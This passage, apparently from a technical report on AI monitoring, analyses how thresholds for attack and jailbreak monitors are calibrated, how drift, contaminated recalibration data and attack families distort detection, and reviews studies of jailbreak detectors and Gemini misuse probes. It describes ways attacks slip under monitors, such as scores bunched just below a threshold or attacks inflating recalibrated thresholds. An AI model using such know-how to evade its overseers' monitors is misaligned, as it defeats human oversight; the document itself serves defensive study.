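The operator can also keep one threshold and weight each calibration task by the new share of its type divided by the old share. Coding tasks get a weight of 0.79, data-analysis tasks 1 and system-administration tasks 4. The operator then raises the threshold until the tasks above it carry 1% of the total weight. This requires no new scores, and the operator can count the new shares without knowing which tasks are attacks.

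The small sample is a problem here too. If the three false-positive rates fall by the same factor as the threshold rises, only about four system-administration tasks remain above the final threshold, and they carry three quarters of the weight of all tasks above it. The relative error of the false-positive rate then grows from 22% to about 40%, which makes the threshold about as uncertain as one based on six equally weighted tasks.

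The general version of this method, weighted conformal prediction, weights each calibration task by how common such tasks are in the new traffic relative to the calibration set. Hakim and colleagues note that this ratio must be known or possible to estimate from unlabelled deployment data. The method also assumes that a given task would still get the same score as before. Weighting cannot correct for types of task that are missing from the calibration set.

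Operators who have no list of task types might estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish old tasks from new ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this with four safety classifiers, models that rate prompts as harmful or safe. The method failed for three of them. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and with so many numbers the estimator separated the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. It then gave every calibration prompt the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to not reweighting, and the output showed no sign of the failure. For one classifier, a milder form of the problem appeared even when both groups were random halves of the same data.

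The method aims to include the true label in its answer for 90% of prompts. On one kind of shifted prompt, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the actual share from 55.5% to 88.5% for the classifier Llama Guard. However, Leong's calibration prompts were all safe and the new prompts were all harmful, so the experiment shows how the weights can go wrong, but not how well they would correct for a new mix of benign tasks.

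### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent scores with a reference sample and warns the operator when they differ too much. Leong's alarm uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. To choose the alarm level, Leong recorded the largest value of D in each of 50 streams of benign prompts and took the 97th percentile.

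The main test consisted of 800 runs. In each, 500 safe prompts were followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The alarm went off in every run, but Leong counts 86.8% of the runs as valid detections, in which the alarm followed the change and stayed silent on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 40 prompts.

These conditions were much easier to detect than a change in the task mix, because every prompt after the switch came from the new source. In a simulation where only some prompts were new, the alarm detected them in 80% of runs only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts.

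In the running example, system administration's share of tasks grows by 15 percentage points. Under the same normal assumption as before, this moves D by only about 0.07, and two samples of 100 tasks from unchanged traffic often differ by more than that. A much larger window would reveal the change, but counting flags works better. The threshold depends on the top 1% of scores, while D mostly reflects the middle. The operator expects 100 flags in 10,000 tasks, give or take 10, and the new mix produces 220.

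Ordinary variety can also set off the alarm. When Leong combined safe prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the alarm's own false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The operator therefore has to calibrate both the alarm and the threshold on representative traffic. A silent alarm is also weak evidence that no attacks are arriving. When Leong streamed attacks that one classifier had already mistaken for safe prompts, that classifier's alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

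### Drift or attack?

When the number of flags rises, the operator wants to know whether users have changed their habits or someone is attacking. If π is the share of attacks in the traffic and d the detection rate, the share of all tasks that the monitor flags is

F = (1 − π) · Σ w_j · f_j + π · d.

The operator observes F = 2.2%. Either the new task mix or the new model version that raised coding scores would produce this figure without any attacks. An attack rate of 1.6% with unchanged benign traffic would also produce it. The operator can't tell from this total alone which explanation is correct.

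Counting tasks by type narrows the possible causes of the extra flags but doesn't show for certain whether they are attacks. If the share of system administration has quadrupled, the mixture formula accounts for all the extra flags, but the added tasks could include attacks if attackers prefer tasks with access to servers. If the shares haven't changed, the extra flags may come from benign tasks that score differently or from attacks within a type. Leong's alarm is ambiguous in the same way, because it responds to changes in the proportion of harmful prompts as well as changes in the wording.

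Reading the flagged tasks gives better evidence. If 1.6% of the traffic were attacks, reviewers who read 100 random flagged tasks would find about 55 attacks. With drift alone, they would find almost none. Reviewers can therefore easily confirm or rule out a large wave of attacks, as long as they recognise an attack when they read one.

Small increases in attacks are harder to detect from the daily number of flags. Twenty additional attacks a day would add about 15 flags, fewer than the 31 by which the daily count normally varies. A shift of one percentage point from coding to system administration adds 80 flags, the same number that 107 additional attacks would add.

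### Recalibrating on live traffic

The obvious response to drift is to reset the threshold using recent tasks. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) recommends this rolling calibration for its detector of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. The detector is for services in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects each word fragment. An unusual acceptance rate suggests that the large model is behaving abnormally. The rate measures how well the small model predicts the large one, which presumably varies with the kind of text even without a backdoor. A baseline from last month's tasks could therefore be wrong for this month's.

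Live traffic may contain attacks, however. If the operator places the threshold so that 1% of all recent tasks exceed it, the new threshold t satisfies

(1 − π) · P(benign score > t) + π · P(attack score > t) = 1%.

With the benign scores and red-team attacks of the running example, this gives:

| Attacks in the traffic | New threshold | Benign tasks flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
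| None | 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 2.48 | 0.65% | 70% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.09% | 45% |

The effect is negligible when two in 100,000 tasks are attacks, but it grows quickly once attacks are about as common as audits. If 1% of tasks are audited and a share π of tasks are attacks, the detection rate can't exceed 1%/π, so it is at most 50% when 2% of tasks are attacks.

Part of that loss comes from the audit budget, because 1,000 audits cannot cover 2,000 attacks. Recalibration also removes a warning. The old threshold would have flagged about 2,480 tasks a day, and the overflow would have alerted the operator, but the new threshold keeps the queue at its normal length. The only remaining sign is that about 910 of the 1,000 audited tasks are attacks, which helps only if reviewers identify them.

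If attacks get into the data used for recalibration, the operator can largely prevent the damage by removing confirmed attacks first. Attacks raise the threshold only when they score above it, and reviewers see those attacks during audits. Suppose 0.5% of tasks are attacks, and reviewers find and remove every attack above a threshold of 2.33. The remaining attacks all score below 2.33, so the recalculated threshold stays almost exactly the same. This depends on auditing every task above the old threshold, about 1,370 a day in this example, and recognising every attack among them. Removing tasks that merely look suspicious makes the new threshold too low, which sends more benign tasks to audit.

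Online adaptation carries the same risk. A simple version updates the threshold c after every task:

c ← c + η · (flag − 0.01),

where flag is 1 if the monitor flagged the task and 0 if it did not, and η is a small step. Each flag raises the threshold a little, and each unflagged task lowers it by a much smaller amount. Adding up the updates over T tasks shows that the average flag rate differs from 1% by exactly (c_end − c_start) / (ηT). With η = 0.05 and 100,000 tasks, a threshold that ends the day within 2 units of where it began has flagged between 0.96% and 1.04% of tasks. This holds for any kind of drift, with no assumption about the scores. But the rule controls the share of all tasks that the monitor flags, and attacks count towards it. Under a steady stream of attacks the threshold would settle near the values in the table.

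To separate legitimate mail from phishing without labels, Hakim and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled mail, treated the lower curve as legitimate and set a 1% threshold from it. This worked for their own detector on the 2025 collection, where its false-positive rate was at most 0.3%. With the 2002 calibration source, however, the share of phishing it caught fell from 86% to 62%. The best trained detector flagged 5.0% and 8.3% of legitimate mail with two of the calibration sources, and 0.8% with the third. Knowing the true share of phishing did not help, since every method then flagged between 5.5% and 8.5%. On the older collections, the bell-curve method largely fixed the problem for the trained detectors.

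Roughly half of the 2025 mail was phishing, so the two curves had two large groups to fit. If only two tasks in 100,000 are attacks, the curves would more likely separate benign coding from benign system administration, and the threshold would then be based on coding alone.

When a monitor measures distance from supposedly normal examples, contamination of those examples can affect the scores as well as the threshold. Naagarajan and Streif added failed runs to their set of successful ones until the failures made up 30% of it. The AUROC of a score based on each run's text fell from 0.857 to 0.753. The score based on internal activations was unaffected, probably because most steps in a failed run still look normal. Naagarajan and Streif measured only how well the scores ranked the runs, so a threshold set from the contaminated examples could still have been badly wrong.

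When a new model version causes the drift, the operator can run that version on a stored set of ordinary requests instead of relying on live traffic, and score the results type by type. No outside attacker can add anything to the stored set, and since the requests are the same as before, a change in scores can't come from a new task mix. Somebody still has to check the results before they go into the calibration set, because the new version could itself misbehave on an ordinary request.

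## What does the threshold guarantee against attacks nobody has seen?

When the task mix changes, the operator gets a longer or shorter queue of flagged tasks. When attackers change what they do, the queue barely moves. To isolate this effect, suppose that benign traffic stays exactly as it was at calibration, so that the threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign tasks. The detection rate of 75% came from the red-team attacks, whose scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1. If real attacks have the same spread but a mean of μ, the detection rate is

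d(μ) = 1 − Φ(2.33 − μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table assumes two attacks a day, as at Axelsson's rate.

| Mean attack score | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC | Attacks caught a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 | 550 |
| 2 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 | 270 |
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 0.76 | 67 |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.50 | 7 |
| −1 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.24 | fewer than 1 |

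If the mean attack score falls from 3 to 1, the queue loses about 1.3 flags a day, but its daily size already varies by 31. Over a year, reviewers would find 67 attacks instead of 550. They would also find about 67 if the red-team estimate were right and attacks arrived once every four days instead of twice a day, so the operator could easily mistake worse detection for fewer attacks.

The scores of the caught attacks help an operator estimate the detection rate only if the operator assumes a shape for the distribution of attack scores. Caught attacks score about 3.4 on average when the mean of all attacks is 3, and about 2.8 when it is 1. But if half of the attacks have mean 3 and the other half have mean 0, the caught attacks still average about 3.4, because nearly all of them come from the first half. The operator would then conclude that the detection rate is 75% when it is 38%.

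In the last row of the table, attacks score lower than benign tasks, so the detection rate falls below the false-positive rate. This can happen with real detectors. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a 2019 finding that generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data, can assign a higher likelihood to data from a different source than to the data they were trained on. A monitor that scored tasks by how improbable they were under such a model would rate tasks from that other source as especially normal.

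### Why benign data cannot bound the miss rate

Let A be the set of tasks that the monitor flags, P the distribution of benign tasks and Q the distribution of attacks. Calibration sets P(A) to about 1%. The detection rate is Q(A), and the calibration set doesn't restrict Q. Suppose every attack scores below the threshold of 2.33, as 99% of benign tasks do. Then Q(A) is zero. If attacks have the same score distribution as benign tasks, Q(A) is about 1%.

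A larger calibration set doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the operator knows P exactly. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, start from that assumption. They describe detection as a game in which the defender picks a rule with a false-positive rate of at most δ and an adversary, who may know the rule, then picks Q. The rule can be random, flagging task x with probability r(x). Since the smallest value of a function can't exceed its average,

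min r(x) ≤ average of r(x) over benign tasks ≤ δ.

An adversary who can choose any task puts every attack where r is smallest, so no rule can guarantee a detection rate above δ. In the running example, the best possible guarantee is 1%, which the operator can achieve by ignoring the scores and auditing a random 1% of tasks. The threshold of 2.33 guarantees nothing. But random audits would catch only 1% of the red-team attacks, while the threshold would catch 75%. Hardly anyone would give up that much detection for a 1% guarantee, which suggests that protection against every conceivable attack is the wrong goal. El-Yaniv and Nisenson also study versions of the game that limit the adversary's choice.

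A real attack has to do harm, so it can't be a copy of a harmless task. But it could still get the same score as one, because a monitor reduces a long record to a single number, and that is enough for the argument to hold. To rule this out, the operator has to claim that harm raises the score. That may well be true of a good monitor, but benign tasks can't test the claim because they contain no harm.

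*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* bounds the false-positive rate of a threshold set from safe data, but notes that controlling false positives alone does not bound the rate at which the detector misses unsafe inputs. The next proposition also assumes that enough safe scores lie near the threshold. This limits how far the estimated threshold can be from the ideal one, but the result still concerns only decisions on safe inputs.

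The result covers unsafe inputs only under a further assumption, that few of their scores lie close to the threshold. Under that assumption, a detector fitted to a sample of safe data misses about as many unsafe inputs as the same detector fitted to unlimited safe data, provided that the two versions group inputs in nearly the same way. This doesn't limit how many attacks either version misses, so if the version with unlimited data misses 90% of them, the one fitted to a sample will also miss about 90%.

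### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

Machine-learning theorists study a more general problem called out-of-distribution detection, in which an algorithm sees only data of a known kind and must learn to recognise data of any other kind. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the problem learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the benign sample grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of benign and novel distributions under consideration.

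Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always learn the best detection rule from benign data alone if every pair of benign and novel distributions is possible. Flagging nothing avoids all errors on benign data and flagging everything avoids all errors on novel data, but no rule can do both when the two kinds of data overlap. The best compromise then depends on how common the novel data are, which can't be learned from the benign sample. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so ranking the data well is no easier to guarantee than classifying them.

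Fang and colleagues show that, even without the overlap, the problem is learnable for detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Then a large enough benign sample contains nearly everything that benign traffic can produce, and a sufficiently flexible algorithm can flag the rest. Records of an AI system's work are too varied for collecting such a sample to be practical.

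Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the required sample size differ from case to case. Even so, they find that a lack of overlap is not sufficient by itself. They prove that any one of these additional assumptions is:

- Novel inputs lie at least some known distance from all benign ones.
- The density of either the benign or the novel data is smooth, in the sense that it cannot change abruptly.
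- Benign inputs fill a convex region (one without holes or dents) and have a continuous distribution.

Under the distance assumption, no attack can lie within distance τ of a benign task, so the operator can pass every new task within τ of some calibration task and flag all the others. This detector catches every attack from the first day. At first it also flags many benign tasks, because the calibration set leaves gaps, but false alarms become rarer as the set grows.

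Here the threshold comes from an assumption about attacks, and the benign data only show how many harmless tasks it would send to audit. In the running example, an operator who is sure that every attack scores above 2 can set the threshold at 2 and catch them all. The benign scores show that about 2,280 harmless tasks a day would then go to audit. An operator with time to audit only 1,000 has to assume that every attack scores above 2.33, or accept that some will get through.

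The impossibility theorems set a high standard, since they ask for a detector that comes close to the best possible in every case. An operator might be satisfied with catching half of all attacks, and weaker assumptions can support weaker guarantees. Suppose the operator knows that attack scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ but not what shape their distribution has. If μ is above the threshold t, Cantelli's inequality gives

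detection rate ≥ (μ − t)² / (σ² + (μ − t)²).

If attack scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the guaranteed detection rate is 31%. The higher figure of 75% comes from assuming that the scores are normally distributed. If the mean is 2, there is no guarantee. In both cases, the operator needs information about attack scores that benign samples don't contain.

Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that detectors work in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks satisfy conditions like theirs. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Both can be right, and the question for a monitor is whether future attacks will resemble the benchmarks.

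### Why a high AUROC does not help

A high AUROC does not guarantee any margin against unfamiliar attacks. In the running example, an AUROC of 0.98 was compatible with detection rates from 54% to 89%, and the rate can be far lower. If attack scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2, the AUROC is about 0.975, but the threshold of 2.33 catches only 5% of attacks. A typical attack scores higher than 97.7% of benign tasks, but reviewers only have time for the top 1%.

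It is possible to work out how high the AUROC must be before it guarantees anything. Compare a random attack with a random benign task. With probability α, the benign task is one that the monitor flags, and an attack can outscore it only by exceeding the threshold too, which happens at most at the detection rate d. With probability 1 − α, the benign task is below the threshold, and the attack outscores it with probability at most 1. So

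AUROC ≤ α·d + (1 − α), and therefore d ≥ (AUROC − 1 + α) / α.

With α at 1%, any AUROC up to 0.99 is compatible with a detection rate of zero. An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees 50%.

Tightly bunched attack scores also make detection depend on which examples happened to be in the calibration sample. The 95% range for the true false-positive rate is 0.6% to 1.5%. Across that range, detection varies between about 69% and 80% for the red-team attacks, and between less than 1% and 19% for the bunched attacks.

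*Local Sparsity* reports results for a standard anomaly detector, the one-class support vector machine, on two language models. Its AUROC was similar on both, at 0.829 on Ministral 8B and 0.841 on LLaMA3 8B. But at a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 69% of unsafe inputs on Ministral 8B and 19% on LLaMA3 8B.

### A test with twelve families of attacks

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested how well several detectors recognise jailbreaks when the threshold is set from benign prompts. They used four older chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve attack families, groups of attacks made with the same strategy.

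Four of the detectors use signals from inside the language model. MTK compares a prompt with a bank of benign and malicious examples, and GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients with those of safe and unsafe references. HiddenDetect checks the model's hidden states for signs of refusal, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. The researchers added a perplexity detector as a baseline, which measures how improbable the text is.

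They first set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' messages from ToxicChat, MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts, depending on the model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On a second collection of real messages, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

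This benign drift also made detection look better than it was. With the Dolly threshold, the linear probe caught 95% of attacks on Llama-2 and 77% on Vicuna, averaged across attack families. After the researchers recalibrated the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, those averages fell to 71% and 40%.

Recalibration brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, close to the target. Its detection rate then varied greatly between families, in ways that the AUROC didn't predict:

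| Attack family | Model | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| SAA | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| SAA | Mistral | 0.981 | 100% |
| Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Zulu | Llama-3 | 0.975 | 75.2% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-2 | 0.969 | 93.6% |
| AutoDAN | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |

SAA adds an optimised suffix to a request, the Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak templates automatically. If benign and attack scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the two low SAA detection rates would have been about 73% and 55%. Instead, the SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold. On Llama-2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased SAA detection from 11.4% to 100%.

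The original SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so the failure might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests. MTK detected 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, about the same as for the original prompts.

Such gaps were common. Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. In some other cases, the detector failed to rank attacks above benign prompts. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it nearly always rated these attacks as less suspicious than benign prompts. Lowering the threshold slightly can help when attacks score just below it, but not when they score lower than almost all benign traffic.

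At the running example's 1% target, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. On Llama-2, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.935 but caught 12.5%, while the perplexity detector caught 17.1% with a mean AUROC of only 0.574. The perplexity detector did better because it caught every SAA prompt and MTK caught none. These figures are imprecise because 1% of the 500 benign test prompts is only five.

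### Changing the examples that a detector compares against

MTK's scores depend on its bank of 1,600 example prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the bank using 50 random seeds and kept the test prompts fixed, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The 100% in the table above came from the settings released with MTK.

They then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples, either with ordinary malicious prompts as a control or with prompts resembling SAA. None of the new examples appeared in the test set. After each change, they recalibrated the threshold to a 5% false-positive rate. The results are averages over three banks:

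| Model | SAA: original bank | SAA: control | SAA: SAA-like examples | Other families: original bank | Other families: control | Other families: SAA-like examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

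On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples raised SAA detection from almost none to complete, but lowered detection of the other families by about six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, they slightly reduced SAA detection and removed most of the protection against the other families. The target false-positive rate was 5% in every case, so an operator who checked only that rate could not tell the best of these banks from the worst.

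The way MTK computes its scores probably explains much of this. At each layer of the language model, it counts the malicious examples that are closer to the prompt than the nearest benign ones. It then scores how far the pattern of counts departs from a benign pattern, which is different from measuring malice. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious examples near them than benign prompts did.

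Three of the study's twelve families are variants of one persuasion method, with between 19 and 44 prompts each, but they make up a quarter of every average. The researchers adapted GradSafe for three of the four models and HiddenDetect for all four, so the results are not a ranking of the original detectors. The study measures whether a detector recognises an attack prompt, not whether the prompt would have caused harm. When the researchers checked 40 responses that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of usable harm.

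The tests also cover chat prompts, while the monitor in the running example scores whole tasks. So although they show that a threshold with the right false-positive rate can miss nearly all of an attack family, they don't show how often this would happen with a task monitor. The attacks were published prompts whose makers had not tailored them to these detectors, and attackers who adapt to a detector can evade it more often.

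## How far can red-team attacks stand in for real ones?

Benign tasks can't bound the miss rate, so an operator needs attacks to estimate it. If nobody has recorded a real attack, the operator has to use red-team attacks, which are the source of the 75% detection rate in the running example. How well they can replace real attacks depends on what the operator wants to use them for.

### Three uses for red-team attacks

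Operators use red-team attacks to find a monitor's weaknesses, to estimate its miss rate and to choose its threshold.

Red-team attacks need to resemble real ones least when they are used to find weaknesses. A single attack that does real harm and scores below 2.33 proves that the monitor can miss attacks of that sort, even if no real attacker has tried it. It doesn't show how often the monitor will miss such attacks, because a red team looks for attacks that work rather than typical ones. Once the operator has used the attack to repair the monitor, the attack is no longer a fair test of the repaired version. The repair can also make the monitor worse at catching other attacks. In one case, adding new examples of one attack family made a jailbreak detector worse at recognising others.

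Estimating the miss rate requires much more. The red-team attacks must score like real ones, and the attack families must appear in the same proportions. If v_j is family j's share of real attacks and d_j is the detection rate for that family, then

detection rate = Σ v_j · d_j.

The red team chooses what share of its attacks comes from each family, and nobody knows the shares among real attacks. Suppose it writes equally many attacks from each of six families, and the monitor catches 90% of the attacks from five families and none from the sixth. The monitor then catches 75% of the red team's attacks. If half of all real attacks come from the sixth family and the rest from the other five, it catches 45% of real attacks.

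Red-team attacks can stand in for real ones in choosing a threshold if both lead to the same choice. A fixed audit budget sets the threshold at 2.33 regardless of the attacks, so they affect the choice only if the operator instead weighs false alarms against misses. Suppose one percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten points of misses. The best rule then flags the scores at which the density of attacks is at least ten times that of benign tasks. For the red-team attacks, which have a mean score of 3, this puts the threshold at 2.27. If their mean were 1, the same rule would put it at 2.80 and catch only 4% of them, because catching more would cause too many false alarms.

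### Tuning a threshold on the wrong attacks

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of tuning data matters for monitors designed to reject images that a classifier has labelled wrongly. They built 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image collections, two neural networks and four scoring methods. They tested each monitor on nine threats: three sets of images from unfamiliar classes, three distortions (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image to cause an error.

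For every monitor and threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat that the monitor would face in the test
- ordinary images and the other eight threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats.

Tuning on the true threat worked best. Adding the true threat to a pool of the other eight made no significant difference, probably because it made up only a ninth of the pool.

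Dang and colleagues found that the pool of unrelated threats worked better than ordinary images alone when they tuned for the F1 score (the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct). Ordinary images alone worked better when they tuned for the g-mean (the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct predictions accepted). When they compared the better version of each approach, ordinary images alone did better on the g-mean, and there was no significant difference on F1. They advise operators who don't know the threat to tune on ordinary data alone, for the g-mean.

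Dang and colleagues examined one case to see why the pool helped so little. Some of its threats were so subtle that the classifier's errors on them scored like correct predictions. Others distorted images so much that even correct predictions looked suspicious. The scores of both errors and correct predictions therefore spread out, and the best threshold for the pool was too low when they tuned for F1 and too high when they tuned for the g-mean.

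An operator who monitors an AI system should apply this result with care. The classifier got between 7% and 27% of the "ordinary" images wrong, depending on the collection and network, so the tuning data always contained examples of what the monitor had to catch, while a benign calibration set contains none. The g-mean also ignores the audit budget. In the running example, it is highest at a threshold of 1.5, which would send about 6,700 benign tasks a day to audit.

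No one appears to have published a repeat of this four-way comparison on language models, but several results bear on it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that gives each prompt a probability of being an attack. The mean probability was 0.79 for one jailbreak family (GCG), 0.63 for another (Base64) and 0.05 for a third (DrAttack). The filter's default threshold of 0.25 works for the first two, but DrAttack's mean is so low that at most about a fifth of its prompts can score above the threshold. The scores of the 2,000 benign test prompts had a 99th percentile of 0.0087 and a maximum of 0.027. An operator who followed the running example's procedure would therefore have set the threshold near 0.0087 without looking at any attacks, and would probably have caught far more of the DrAttack prompts.

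A threshold tuned on easily recognised attacks can fall anywhere in the wide gap between their scores and those of benign tasks. A threshold set from benign data and a budget falls at the bottom of that gap, so it can still catch attacks that score lower than expected. However, the benign prompts in *Reflex-Guard* all came from one benchmark, and more varied benign traffic might well score higher.

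Two other papers report that a single threshold can work well. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) set the threshold of a backdoor detector at the 95th percentile of about 100 benign samples. The detector caught 99% to 100% of the attacks on two language models, with false-positive rates between 5% and 8%. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that its threshold remained effective against five types of attack on models that read both images and text. It reports F1 scores, which depend on how common attacks are in the test set, so they don't give the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Both detectors seem to separate their test attacks from benign inputs so well that the exact threshold matters little.

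### Thresholds for Gemini's misuse probes

Google DeepMind had to choose a threshold for a deployed product when it built monitors for requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error in which flagging ordinary prompts counted ten times as much as missing attacks.

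They deliberately tuned and tested on different kinds of data. The tuning data consisted of short attack prompts and short ordinary prompts unrelated to coding. The test data included ordinary coding prompts, harmless questions about security, very long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and two sets of disguised attacks. They made one set by applying published jailbreaks to short attack prompts. For the other, a language model rewrote attack prompts as stories, and a second model checked that the answers were still harmful.

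| Test data | Error measured | Selected probe | Plain attention probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | False positives | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Long ordinary prompts | False positives | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Short harmless security questions | False positives | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Harmless security conversations | False positives | 11.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
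| Long attacks | Misses | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| Published jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% |

On short attacks, which most resemble the tuning data, the three probes differed by about five percentage points. On long attacks, the selected probe missed 3% and the other two missed nearly all of them. An operator who had tested only short attacks would have had little reason to prefer one design over another.

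The linear probe averages its readings over the whole prompt, which can contain about a million tokens (word fragments), so a short harmful request hardly affects the result. Another design adds up the highest readings instead. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts, since a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high reading. A threshold tuned on short prompts can therefore miss attacks in long prompts or flag long prompts that are harmless.

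Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have large error bars, and they suspect that some prompts were wrongly labelled. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 3% and 88%. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They state that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Attack families as the unit of evidence

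Attacks that use the same strategy tend to get similar scores, so a monitor often catches nearly all of them or nearly none. Testing many of them therefore gives less evidence than testing the same number of attacks with different strategies.

Suppose a red team writes 300 attacks, 50 from each of six families, and the monitor catches all of them. If the attacks were independent, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 1%. But if the monitor always catches or misses a whole family together, the operator has only six observations, and the 95% upper limit on the share of such families it misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%.

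Most cases lie between these extremes. Let p be the miss rate, n the number of attacks, m the number in each family and ρ the correlation between misses of two attacks from the same family. Each attack adds p(1−p) to the variance of the total number of misses, and its correlation with the m−1 others in its family adds (m−1)ρ·p(1−p). Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the measured miss rate:

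p(1−p)/n · [1 + (m−1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which also reduced the effective number of tasks when each customer submitted several. With 50 attacks per family and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so 300 attacks provide as much information as about 19 independent ones.

| Correlation within a family | Effective number of attacks | 95% upper limit on the miss rate if the monitor misses none |
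|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 51 | 6% |
| 0.3 | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The red team can't fix this by writing more attacks of the same kinds. At a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 attacks from the six families give only as much information as 20 independent ones. Spreading the original 300 over 60 families of five makes them equivalent to about 136. If the red team could write one attack for each of 59 families and the monitor caught them all, that would show that the monitor catches at least 95% of such families.

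When a monitor catches every attack, the results contain no information about ρ, so the operator has to estimate it from other tests by dividing the variance of the families' miss rates by p(1−p). If we treat the five attack sets in the Gemini study as families of equal size, this gives a ρ of about 0.2 for the selected probe and 0.5 for the plain attention probe. Five sets are too few for a precise estimate, but 0.3 seems realistic.

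It isn't always obvious how to group attacks into families. The Gemini study's test set has 17,108 jailbreak prompts built from only 918 short attack prompts, so many share a request as well as a method. In the earlier jailbreak tests, prompts with different requests but the same optimised-suffix method had almost the same detection rate as the originals, so the method mattered more than the request. Exploits of programming tests can also cluster by problem. *hacktrace* (2026) collected 333 successful exploits, but they came from only 20 problems, and three of those supplied 80% of the exploits. If all exploits of the same problem scored alike, the 333 would provide less information than five independent ones.

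Even the 61% figure depends on the six families being a random sample of those real attackers use. Red teams usually pick families they already know, which are also the ones the monitor's designers are most likely to have considered.

### Testing on families left out

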